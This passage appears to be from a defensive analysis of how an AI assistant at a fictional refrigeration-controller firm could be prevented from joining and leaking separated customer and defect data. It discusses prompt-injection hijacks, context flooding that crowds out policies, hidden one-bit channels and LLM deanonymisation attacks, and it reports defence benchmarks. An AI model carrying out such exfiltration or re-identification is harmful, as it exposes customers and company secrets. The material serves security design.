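In Das's pseudocode, the purpose, fields, scope and use count all come from the request. The authorisation service then validates them, but the pseudocode doesn't specify what the service compares them with. If the assistant writes the request, a hijacker can enter "ticket triage" as the purpose. Attestation doesn't help here, because an assistant hijacked by a malicious ticket is still running the software that the company approved. It is more useful against an intruder who has replaced the software.

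As with the token server, the purpose has to come from something the assistant cannot alter. At Tarnbrook, the ticket system could open a triage session when a support engineer opens a ticket, and limit the permit to that ticket. An attacker who planted instructions in the ticket could then get the customer tier for that ticket only. This works well for routine work but badly for open questions, because a manager who asks why Northquay seems unhappy has not chosen a purpose from a list and may not know which records she needs.

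### Who writes the scopes

Das leaves the decision about which joins are acceptable to the company, which must supply it in a form that software can check. For Tarnbrook's eight connected systems, the number of combinations of two or more is

2^8 − 8 − 1 = 247

Ten purposes would require 2,470 decisions, and his scopes are finer than this, since "customer to open ticket" and "customer to closed ticket" would be separate entries. In practice, Tarnbrook would write a few dozen scopes and refuse all other joins. That is the safe default, but staff with a legitimate new question would have to wait until somebody adds a rule.

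Scopes also go out of date. Tallam points out that team memberships and agent settings change without a matching review of permissions, so a system can drift from its policy even without an attacker. Raising the epoch when a project's membership changes cancels old permits, but it doesn't correct a scope that was too wide from the start.

Someone also has to own these rules. If the head of support writes the scopes for her own questions, she authorises her own joins, and anyone who steals her sign-in can authorise them too. The mapping store's administrator has no stake in the answers but doesn't know which joins the business needs. Tarnbrook could require the owners of both datasets to agree. A scope linking customers to defects would then need approval from the head of support, who is responsible for the customer records, and the quality manager, who is responsible for the defect reports.

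### The draft's standing and evidence

Das submitted the 26-page first version to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on 26 August 2026. The 59-page version 02 followed on 6 September and expires on 10 March 2027 unless he renews it. He intends it as an informational document rather than a standard. The "Network Working Group" in its header is a conventional heading and doesn't mean that a working group has adopted the draft. Adopted drafts normally have "ietf" in the file name where this one has Das's surname.

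The related patent application could affect companies that want to use the design. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR* (Das, 2026), which discloses intellectual property rights for five of his other drafts, states that no claims have been granted yet and offers licences on reasonable terms, possibly for a fee. The offer covers only claims that are necessary to implement a specification the IETF has adopted, so a company that builds its own version of the design today can't rely on it. The company would also find it hard to check for overlap, since one of the listed applications is about 8,598 pages long.

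The evidence that the design works is a small Python program, also written by Das. Its three vaults are objects in one running process, so anyone who takes over the process controls all three, and the program would fail the independent-control test. Das acknowledges this and calls the program a reference rather than a security product. He wrote its 16 tests, which check, for example, that the program refuses a replayed permission, a changed destination or a join that the relationship vault has not approved. The cases he lists don't include a hijacked model, and he reports no attempt by an outsider to break the design.

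He also timed the program over 500 runs on one machine. The median for the whole path was 2.38 milliseconds:

| Stage | Median, milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Creating the permit | 0.11 |
| Three vault decisions | 0.62 |
| Building the temporary view | 0.52 |
| Sealing, checking and releasing the output | 1.09 |

The join takes about 1.26 milliseconds, a little over half of the total. The figures leave out the model, the network, remote databases, key-management hardware and any human approval, so they show only that the bookkeeping takes little time. If each store were a 20-millisecond round trip away, three calls in a row would take 60 milliseconds. Das argues that the stores can decide at the same time, which would cut this to about 20. But in his pseudocode the mapping store receives the pieces that the other two release, so its call has to wait for theirs and the total would be nearer 40.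 Any of these delays is small next to the seconds a model takes to write an answer.

### Keeping the rule out of the assistant

The store has to apply whatever condition Tarnbrook chooses, because a rule in the assistant's instructions can stop working during a long session. *Data Agents Under Attack* describes how an attacker can submit complex requests until the query results fill the model's context window and crowd out the policies, so that a previously blocked query gets through. It also finds shared logins in many such deployments, and if the store receives only a shared login, it can't apply a condition about the person asking.

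*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes moving such rules into the data systems, so that administrators can set them without relying on whoever builds the agent. Its early policy language, FlowGuard, works by rewriting queries, and the paper reports low overhead. Rules applied by the database still apply when the assistant has been hijacked.

### The Chinese Wall rule

David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall rule in 1989 for firms that advise competing clients. An analyst may start with any client's records. Once she has read one bank's records, the system refuses her every other bank's, though she may still read an oil company's. The rule groups the records of each client into a dataset and puts competing clients into the same conflict class. A person may open dataset d if, for every dataset d' that they have already opened,

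d = d' or class(d) ≠ class(d')

Tarnbrook could put the mapping store and the defect tracker in one conflict class. A session that has read a defect report then couldn't fetch links to customers, and vice versa. The hijacker in the refused case would fail at the second request, whatever purpose the assistant claimed and however harmless each request looked. The stores would only need to share which of the two each reader has opened, without needing an inference score or a list of 247 combinations.

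The rule fits most jobs at Tarnbrook. Engineers can diagnose a fault without knowing the customer, and the support desk can ring a customer without reading unannounced defects. The head of support is the exception, and under the rule the only option is to refuse her.

The stores also have to keep their records of who has read what for long enough. If they delete these records when a session ends, a hijacker can use one session to save the defect reports in a shared file and a second session to read the file and fetch the links. Brewer and Nash anticipated this kind of relay and added a rule on writing, which stops people from copying one client's confidential records to a place where a competitor's adviser could read them. Tarnbrook could similarly stop a session that has read defect reports from saving anything where the support desk's assistant can find it. The stores could also keep each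 person's record until the company announces the defect, when the wall is no longer needed.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a session's history to restrict where an agent may send information, rather than which other stores it may read. It marks all of a person's sensitive records as high. After an agent reads one, the rule treats everything in the agent's context as sensitive and applies the restriction. This would stop a hijacker from mailing the grid to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from building it, since customer names and defect reports would carry the same mark. The rule is designed for an agent that handles one person's data, and a company with 2,000 customers and several kinds of secret would need more levels.

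### A second person's approval

The head of support's grid needs a condition under which a join is allowed. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people can hold the keys and no single accident, deception or breach of trust can then open it. They called this separation of privilege, and a bank's safe-deposit box works the same way. Tallam traces the related idea of separation of duty to a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents and compares the arrangement to the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted an edict, another reviewed it and a third carried it out.

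At Tarnbrook, the quality manager could be the second person to approve a join. When the head of support asks for the grid on Thursday, his phone shows that she wants to match 40 accounts with 6 defects, once, to view on her own screen. The mapping store must write that message itself from the request it received. If the assistant wrote it, a hijacker could describe the join as routine maintenance.

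The approval gives little protection unless the quality manager's sign-in passes the same independent-control test as the stores. A manager who sees the same message thirty times a day will stop reading it, so Tarnbrook should require approval only for the few joins that would do real harm.

### Limits on the rate of joins

A limit on the number of links per hour requires no judgement from anyone, but it has to be set according to how many links an attacker would need. At 20 links an hour, a thief who wants every customer's link needs four days, but a competitor who wants only the 40 major accounts needs two hours. A thief who already has the tickets and the defect reports can request links only for the complaints that match a defect. If there are 30 of these, and each ticket has its own pseudonym, that takes an hour and a half.

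Tarnbrook can set a much lower limit for the major accounts, for example 3 links a day for each member of staff, so that collecting 40 links would take 14 days. It should also set a company-wide total, because an attacker who holds five people's sessions could otherwise use five allowances. The limit mostly slows an attacker down, so somebody has to receive an alert when one person reaches it several days in a row.

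The four conditions hold up differently against the three kinds of compromise:

| Condition | Hijacked instructions | Stolen credentials | Host taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit as in Das's draft | Stops joins that the hijacker must request by name | Stops a thief who copies a permit or has the key to one store | Intruder can read every view and may be able to request permits |
| Chinese Wall | Stops the grid, if memory outlasts the session | Holds if the stores recognise both keys as one reader's | Intruder can read both sides, in different employees' sessions |
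| Second person's approval | Stops the join if the approver notices something odd | Holds unless the thief also has the approver's sign-in | Intruder waits for an approved join |
| Rate limit | Slows the theft | Slows the theft | Slows new requests, but not reading what is in memory |

The host is the weak point of the Chinese Wall because one assistant serves the engineers and the support desk at the same time, so data that is kept in separate stores comes together in the host's memory. Tarnbrook could run two assistants on separate hosts, one for each side of the wall, and an intruder would then have to take over both to combine the data.

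### Emergency access

None of these conditions can be met when a join is urgent but the mapping store is down or the quality manager's phone is off. Das requires a join to fail when a store doesn't respond, and recommends running backup copies of the service that authorises joins instead of allowing a way around it. Those copies don't help if the quality manager can't be reached.

Suppose Tarnbrook learns on a Saturday night that one batch of controllers is letting food thaw, and it has to ring every customer who received that batch. For such emergencies, Tarnbrook could keep a credential off the assistant's host for the on-call manager to use in person. The credential should give access only to the contacts for one delivery batch, which are all the manager needs, and not to the grid. It should expire after an hour and alert the head of support and the quality manager as soon as anyone uses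 it, so that on Monday they can compare the contacts retrieved with the calls made.

Emergency access is also a risk when there is no emergency. Das lists a support engineer with emergency access to readable data among the risks his design leaves open. He recommends that companies either control this access like any other exit or disable it for sessions that hold joined data. The assistant must not be able to start emergency access, or an attacker could open the mapping store with a ticket that falsely reports an emergency, such as food thawing while nobody answers the phone.

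## Can an assistant work on data it cannot read or send?

Even when Tarnbrook has authorised a join, the assistant may not need to see the result. Suppose eight account managers look after the 40 major accounts between them, and the head of support asks the assistant to tell each affected account manager about the unannounced defects. An ordinary assistant would load the names, the tickets and the defect reports into its context window, match them and write the emails, so anyone controlling it would get the grid. Four methods either prevent the model from reading some of that data or restrict where the model can send it.

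### Filling in names at delivery

The model can match complaints to defects without knowing who complained. It reads tickets under pseudonyms such as 3d07 and writes a message with a placeholder for the customer's name: "Your customer [name for 3d07] has a controller that may be misreading. Please ring them before Friday." A separate delivery service then looks up 3d07 in the mapping store. If the customer is a major account, the service fills in the name, looks up the account manager and sends them the email. Otherwise it drops the message.

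The string 3d07 is an opaque reference, which the model can pass on but cannot look up. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement, in which ordinary software swaps references for real values at the last moment. The software isn't a language model, so no wording in a ticket can change what it does.

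The delivery service must work out the recipient itself, so that a hijacker could send a manager a false alarm but could not address a message to an outsider. The service should also return only "done", because "sent to Anna about Northquay" would give the model the link. Someone who stole the assistant's key to the service could send Tarnbrook's staff unwanted messages but could not read the mapping store. If the service runs on another machine and the assistant can't search the managers' mailboxes, an intruder on the assistant's host would see complaints without names, except for any names that redaction missed.

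*SplitAgent* (Jianshu She, 2026) builds a whole assistant this way. An agent on the company's own machines holds the raw data, runs the sensitive tools and rewrites each document before it goes to a more capable model in the cloud. In the paper's example, a code replaces the company's name in a payment clause, "AMOUNT_LARGE" replaces $150,000, and the quarter replaces the exact date. The rewriting depends on the task, so a contract keeps its clause structure and a support ticket keeps the type of problem.

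The paper compares four arrangements on six kinds of office task, including contract review and customer support:

| Arrangement | Task accuracy | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model sees everything | 92.5% | 0% |
| Everything stays on company machines | 69.2% | 100% |
| Split, with fixed masking rules | 73.2% | 79.7% |
| SplitAgent | 83.8% | 90.1% |

On average, attempts to reconstruct the hidden data, infer sensitive facts or link separate sessions succeeded 90.0% of the time with no defence, 53.2% with fixed masking and 11.0% with SplitAgent.

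These figures are weak evidence. The documents were synthetic, and the paper doesn't explain how it calculated the privacy score, so 90.1% does not mean that nine names in ten stayed hidden. Some claims also disagree with the paper's tables. The paper reports that attack success fell by 89% compared with fixed masking, but a drop from 53.2% to 11.0% is 79%. SplitAgent assumes that the company's side stays secure. SplitAgent would help Tarnbrook if an intruder took over the vendor's host, but an intruder on the machine that does the rewriting would see everything.

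### A planner that never reads the tickets

References can also keep an attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed in 2023 that one model should plan and use tools while another, with no tools, reads untrusted text. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's planner works only from the user's request, and a custom interpreter runs the plan, tracking where each piece of data came from and checking the security rules before every tool call.

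CaMeL's planner writes its plan as code. For the head of support's request, the plan might be:

```
defects = tracker.unannounced()
for ticket in content_store.open_tickets():
    match = reader("Which defect fits, if any?", ticket.text, defects)
    if match in defects.numbers:
        delivery.notify_manager(ticket.reference, match)
```

The planner finishes this program before anything opens a ticket. If a ticket contains an order to mail the account list to an outside address, the reader may try to obey it, but the reader has no mail tool and the program has no line that mails the list. The worst a malicious ticket can do is get matched to the wrong defect. This limit holds only if each ticket gets a fresh reader, because if one reader handled them all, a single ticket could corrupt every answer.

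The planner also needs to know in advance what each tool returns, for example that a ticket has a field called "text". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the standard tool descriptions in two test sets left this out, and that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to be reasonably useful. Writing them is a one-time job for each set of tools.

Reports of CaMeL's cost differ. The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of the attacks with comparable task performance. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, found a much greater loss. Averaged over three models:

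| Test set | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 71.5% | 41.0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | 73.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 0% |

CaMeL's zero for successful attacks on AgentDyn means little, because an assistant that completes no tasks can't carry out an attacker's either. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with different tools and workflows, and incomplete tool descriptions could account for some of the failure. But *AgentDyn* (2026) also reports a sharp loss of usefulness for every defence it tested on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best performer was SecAlign, a Meta model trained to resist injected instructions. It completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn, and the share of successful attacks was 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn.

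CaMeL also does little to prevent mistakes that no attacker caused. *EvoSafeHarness* found that on another test set, Agent-SafetyBench, CaMeL lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour when there was no attack only from 24.6% to 23.3%. CaMeL's guarantee assumes the user's request is genuine. In SearchLeak, the attacker's instructions arrived through a link that the employee clicked, and CaMeL's planner could have treated them as the employee's own. The planner, the reader and the interpreter can all run on one host, and an intruder there would see the data hidden from the planner.

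### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft research system, applies information-flow control to an assistant, so that labels travel with the data and software checks them before the assistant acts. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for whether the data comes from a trusted source and another for who may read it. If a message draws on a ticket and a defect report, then

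readers(message) = readers(ticket) ∩ readers(defect report)

Suppose engineers, account managers and the head of support may read tickets, while engineers, the quality manager and the head of support may read defect reports. Only the engineers and the head of support are on both lists. A rule that every recipient must be on both lists would block a message to a customer about a defect, but it would also block the message the head of support wanted sent to the account manager.

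*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, describes a way round this. The assistant may send data if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if it decided to send before any untrusted text reached the planner. The head of support's request meets the second condition. Once a ticket's text has entered the planner's context, only the first condition can be met, so a hijacker could not send defect reports to a customer.

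FIDES keeps the planner's context trusted by putting untrusted results in variables, which work much like opaque references. The planner can open a variable, but then its context becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks many of its actions. The planner can instead ask an isolated reader a question that allows only a fixed set of answers. A company can choose to accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because the text can influence only one bit. But a single hijacked reader that answered yes or no for all 12,000 tickets could pass on 12,000 bits, or 1,500 characters, enough to spell out new instructions.

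Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacks, mostly with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
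| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Label checks halved the ordinary assistant's average score, and FIDES recovered about 8 points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES scored 16 points higher than the ordinary assistant with checks. Both models date from 2024, so a current model would probably lose fewer points.

Without checks, the ordinary assistant allowed 152 attacks to succeed. Another 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks switched off, because the planner could open a malicious variable and continue. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded three, which the researchers reclassified after examining each case. They did not count attacks that only changed the wording of a text without changing the assistant's plan or breaching confidentiality.

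Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons make the ordinary assistant look better than it is, because in practice companies make such assistants ask a person before any important action. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives its planner the security rules in advance, and measured what share of AgentDojo tasks each system completed without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the ordinary assistant completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

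Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. In the researchers' example, an email lists ten jobs, and approving the email once replaces ten separate approvals. This saves time, but a single mistake can do more harm. If the head of support vouches for a ticket with hidden instructions, Prudentia treats those instructions as trusted.

Prudentia stopped every attack in WASP, a test with simulated Reddit and GitLab websites. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks succeeded against the ordinary assistant, depending on the site and model. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary assistant. But the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which the assistant can do without reading what anyone on the page has written. Tarnbrook's request, however, depends on what is in the tickets.

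PCAS, by Palumbo and colleagues (2026), keeps a graph of which tool calls, results and messages depended on which others, which labels on individual pieces of data do not record. A monitor outside the model checks rules against this graph. Tarnbrook could forbid any message to a customer that depends, even indirectly, on a defect report. The rise in compliance from 48% to 93% that Tallam cites is the result for PCAS. Tallam also reports that no policy violations occurred when the monitor enforced the rules, so the compliance score must count something besides violations.

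Label tracking misses what the assistant reveals by its choice of actions. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that protected data will not flow directly into a forbidden place. At Tarnbrook, the assistant writes only to managers with an affected account, so anyone who can see which managers received a message learns something about the defects without opening one. To hide this, Tarnbrook could message all eight managers every time, even when there is nothing to report to some of them. The guarantee also excludes clues such as timing. It assumes that the data is labelled correctly and that the tracking software is intact, since an intruder on the host could ignore the labels.

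### Queries that return only an answer

The assistant has the least to leak if other software joins the data and returns only an answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. Tarnbrook could put "notify the managers of major accounts affected by defect 4" on such a list. Ordinary software would run the join next to the data stores, send the emails and return at most a count, such as "5 managers notified".

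A hijacker or a thief with the assistant's key could then trigger the listed actions but could not change the recipients or read the links, and an intruder on the host would see only the counts. But ordinary software cannot tell that a complaint about thawing fish matches a note about sensor drift. An engineer would have to mark each ticket with a defect number first, so Tarnbrook would lose the matching that made the assistant useful. A series of counts can also narrow down who a customer is, much as the totals in the donor database did.

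A clean room is a controlled environment where people can run approved queries over combined data without taking the data away. Das points out that clean rooms limit who may run a query but don't necessarily control what happens to the answer. If the answer lists customers by defect and goes to an assistant with a mail tool, an attacker who compromises the assistant can email out the grid that the clean room produced.

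Private set intersection is for two parties that want to find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose a distributor resold some of Tarnbrook's controllers. Tarnbrook doesn't want to hand over the serial numbers of a faulty batch before it announces the defect, and the distributor doesn't want to hand over its sales records. In a standard version of the method, both sides use the same hash function to turn each serial number x into a large number H(x). Tarnbrook raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the distributor raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange lists, and each applies its secret to the other's. A serial number on both lists gives the same result, because

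(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a

The arithmetic uses a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to H(x). If the distributor shuffles Tarnbrook's list before returning it, Tarnbrook learns only how many serial numbers match. The method needs exact matches, so it works for serial numbers but not for complaints. A dishonest party could enter every possible serial number and learn the other party's whole list, so the parties need to agree on a maximum list length.

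### The release gate

Whichever method Tarnbrook uses, something eventually leaves the assistant, such as an email, a file, a web request or text on a screen. A release gate outside the model should check the content, recipient and destination of each output before releasing it. For the managers' messages, the gate would check that each one goes to one of the eight managers, mentions only that manager's customers, and travels through Tarnbrook's mail server.

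Outbound limits are the simplest part. Tarnbrook can limit the host's network connections to the stores, the model and the gate, and the gate can remove links and images from answers before a browser loads them. But connection limits alone are too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a closed environment permits email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send data out in a plausible-looking message.

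Checking recipients isn't enough either, because some attackers are legitimate recipients. Someone who files a malicious ticket at Tarnbrook expects a reply, and sending one would pass the recipient check. The gate then has to detect that the reply mentions an unannounced defect. It could search for known customer names and defect numbers, but a paraphrase might get through. Reader labels are more dependable, because a reply based on a defect report carries the report's restrictions however the model words it.

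Das's gate is meant to release only the exact output it approved. It uses a digest, a short fingerprint of the output that no longer matches if anyone changes a single character.

1. Software encrypts the model's output with a key that the assistant doesn't hold. Das calls the result a sealed output.
2. A separate service opens it and checks it against the current rules, the permitted relationships, the recipient and the destination.
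3. If the output passes, the service stores a receipt and then issues a single-use permission containing the digest, recipient and destination. In Das's sample, the permission expires 15 seconds after the receipt.
4. The mail gateway recomputes the digest, compares the recipient and destination, uses up the permission and sends the message.

A hijacker therefore can't get a harmless message approved and then swap in the grid or change the address. For an assistant that fills in web forms, Das would compute the digest from the values about to leave the machine, because the model's description of what it clicked could be wrong. All of this depends on the judgement in step 2, which is as unsettled as the scoring behind Das's inference budget. Das warns that the protection fails if the gate holds unrestricted plaintext and keys, and suggests requiring several parties to approve the most sensitive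 releases.

Sealing protects the output only once it is encrypted. Before that, the host holds the joined data and the model's draft in readable form, so an intruder there can copy both. The network limits make it harder to get the copy out, but an intruder could still hide data in the wording of messages that the gate approves. A thief who uses a stolen connector key from another computer bypasses the gate.

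### Requests that need free text

All of these methods work best when the assistant can reduce each ticket to a reference, a defect number or a yes-or-no answer. If the head of support changes her request to "tell each affected account manager what the customer said, and suggest a reply", a model has to both read and write free text.

FIDES could do this without exposing the planner by having the reader write the summary into a variable and sending the variable unopened. But the customer's words would still influence the summary. A malicious ticket could make the reader add that the customer has changed bank and that refunds should go to a new account, and the account manager would receive this from Tarnbrook's own assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the same limit for any fixed plan. In their example, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss, and a malicious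 calendar entry can't change the recipient but can rewrite the message.

Opaque references also lose much of their value, because the summary has to include details that may identify the customer. Fixed queries can't produce a summary.

Requests are harder still when the action depends on what the text says, as in "give each customer whatever help they ask for". Costa and colleagues classed about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as data-dependent in this way, compared with 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved reading a file and following the instructions in it. The researchers regard these failures as intended, since FIDES can't distinguish a real bill from an attacker's instructions in the same file.

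Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend narrower ones. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a rough test of how narrow an agent has to be. Without human supervision, an agent should do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access private data, and change something or communicate externally. The changed request needs all three. Tarnbrook could let the assistant read the ticket and draft a plain-text reply in a session that cannot send anything. The account manager would then correct the draft and send it from their own mailbox.

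## Can separated records be linked again without the mapping?

An attacker who holds two of Tarnbrook's stores but not the mapping store can still match records using details that appear in both. Suppose the identity store and the content store each keep a customer's region, service tier and product, because account managers and engineers both use them. These are quasi-identifiers, attributes that are not names but help single out a customer when combined. Giving each store its own pseudonyms doesn't prevent the match, because the attacker can compare these attributes instead.

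### How many customers are unique

With 8 regions, 5 tiers and 10 products there are 400 possible combinations, so Tarnbrook's 2,000 customers average 5 to a combination. A customer is unique if none of the other 1,999 has the same combination. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance of that is

(1 − 1/400)^1999 ≈ 0.007

or about 13 customers in all. The picture changes if both stores also record when the customer's contract began:

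| Details in both stores | Possible combinations | Unique customers |
|---|---|---|
| Region, tier and product | 400 | under 1% |
| The same, plus contract quarter | 1,600 | 29% |
| The same, plus contract month | 4,800 | 66% |
| The same, plus contract week | 20,800 | 91% |

An engineer might keep the contract week only to check whether a warranty has expired, but a thief can use it to identify nine in ten customers by name.

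Real customers are not spread evenly. If the 40 major accounts make up the top tier, only 80 combinations of region and product are possible within it, and the chance that any given account is unique is (1 − 1/80)^39, or 61%. About 24 of the accounts that a competitor most wants would be unique even without the contract date. Other customers are harder to single out because many have the same attributes. If every contract began in one of four weeks in January, the figure in the last row of the table would fall from 91% to 29%.

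A few details can also single out a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, birth date and gender could single out 87% of the US population. It also cites research on mobile phone records in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people.

A thief may not need the identity store, because outside data can take its place. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method gave more weight to rarely rated films and tolerated small errors in ratings and dates. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the test on pools of 1,000 users, starting from a few deliberately blurred ratings. With eight ratings, both the old method and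 two language models found the right user at least 97% of the time. With only two, the old method found the right user 56% to 60% of the time, GPT-5 79% and Claude 4.5 53%. A distributor who remembers roughly when Northquay had two breakdowns has similar clues for picking out Northquay's records among Tarnbrook's tickets.

### Clues in timing, style and subject matter

Suppose the 12,000 tickets arrived over three years of 250 working days each, or 16 a day. If the content store records the minute each ticket arrived, a thief who also has the mail system's headers can usually pair a ticket with the email that caused it. If the store keeps only the date, the thief has about 16 candidate emails for each ticket. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) tested a model on simulated Swiss location traces, which show where a phone was and when. The model identified 72% of the people who could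 be identified unambiguously from the data, but the sample was small and the researchers ran each case only once.

Researchers have long attributed texts to authors by style, such as sentence structure and the use of common words. Lermen and colleagues rely mainly on what people write about. They split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into earlier and later sets, a year apart, and had models match the sets among 10,000 candidates. The models matched about a third of the users, and 99% of their matches were correct. A customer's tickets could be grouped this way even if each ticket had its own pseudonym, for example because one warehouse manager always mentions the same loading bay.

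More text makes matching easier. In a related test on film discussions, with the models set so that 90% of the matches they proposed were correct, they linked 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. A customer who files one short ticket is much harder to link than one who files a complaint every month.

### What language models have changed

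Older linking methods needed matching columns and a specialist to adapt them. A language model can take a description written in ordinary sentences, search the web and propose a name. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this on interviews about AI that Anthropic had published with some details redacted. The model found the specific publication for 6 of the 24 interviews in which a scientist mentioned published work. Some publications have several authors, so this did not always identify a single person. Tallam treats the result as another case of permitted accesses combining into a forbidden one.

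Two other studies used people whose identities the researchers knew. Lermen and colleagues removed the direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people.

| Study | Sample | Identified correctly | Wrong or unconfirmed among confident answers | Cost per attempt |
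|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews | 25% | 1 of 7 | Under $0.50, about 4 minutes |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 forum users | 67% | 10% | $1 to $4 |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | 47% to 48%, best five set-ups | 3% to 11%, strongest six set-ups | 41 to 258 seconds, best five set-ups |

Most of the names the models proposed in Wen and Li's test were wrong, and the low error rates apply only to answers the models marked as high-confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them. With web search switched off, three of the models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

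All three samples favoured the attacker, since the people in them had published work or described themselves in public. Wen and Li tried all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Ko and colleagues identified 10 people from 40 old AOL search histories, chosen for repeated mentions of the same places, jobs or interests, but only 1 from 30 ChatGPT conversations. A two-line complaint about a display is probably more like those ChatGPT conversations than like a long interview.

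A thief with Tarnbrook's identity store, however, has a list of 2,000 candidates and doesn't need to search the whole web. Lermen and colleagues found that a shorter list helps, but not dramatically. When they matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, the models found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, and 90% of their answers were right in both cases.

The lowest match rate comes from a test of heavily protected data. The European Commission requires Alphabet to share Google search records with rival search engines after removing identifying details. Alphabet must drop account numbers and times of day, delete queries containing any name or term that 50 or fewer signed-in people searched for, and publish location and device details only for groups of at least 1,000. It must also split each search history into fragments of at most three queries. d'Entremont,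 Pilgram and colleagues looked for 98,501 named people in these records and found 0.094% of them, about 93 (*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, 2026). Each match took 3 hours of work and cost about €105.

Alphabet paid for the study and checked the matches. The researchers used only public information and did not look for people they knew, so an attacker who has private records or knows someone in the data could do better. The researchers also consider €105 too little to deter anyone.

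### Removing names from the text

Wen and Li tested redaction on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. After software masked the names, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the subjects. Average accuracy across the models fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, because a job, a project and a date can identify someone without a name. Deleting the phrases that a specially trained model flagged as most revealing cut average accuracy to 35.1% and changed 2.64% of the text. Replacing true details with false ones cut it to 34.2%, but Tarnbrook's engineers need true details to diagnose faults.

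Telling the models to protect privacy cut accuracy further, to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. An intruder reading the host's memory would see the name, and a thief using their own model would leave out the instruction.

Tarnbrook's own assistant might also re-link records by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Claude 4.5 identified the person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in up to 25%.

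### Subtracting one permitted answer from another

Permitted totals can expose one of Tarnbrook's customers, as they exposed the political donors in Dobkin and colleagues' database. Suppose the assistant may report totals but not customers. Someone asks how many of the 250 customers in the north-east have complained of sensor drift, and the answer is 31. They then ask the same question without the fish trade, and the answer is 30. If Northquay is the region's only fish business, then

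31 − 30 = 1

and Northquay has complained. Both totals cover more than 200 customers, so a rule that hides small groups would pass them. The questions can also be months apart. If Tarnbrook announces a new customer in October, the difference between September's total and October's may show whether that customer has already had a fault.

### Coarser fields and minimum group sizes

Tarnbrook can make fields less precise. Storing the contract quarter instead of the week cuts the share of unique customers from 91% to 29%. Merging the 8 regions into 2 as well brings the number of combinations back to 400 and the share below 1%, but an engineer would then find it harder to tell whether a fault is related to the local climate. Fields also have to be coarsened consistently across stores. If the region in one store narrows a ticket to five customers and the product in another narrows it to a different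 set of five, only one customer may be in both groups.

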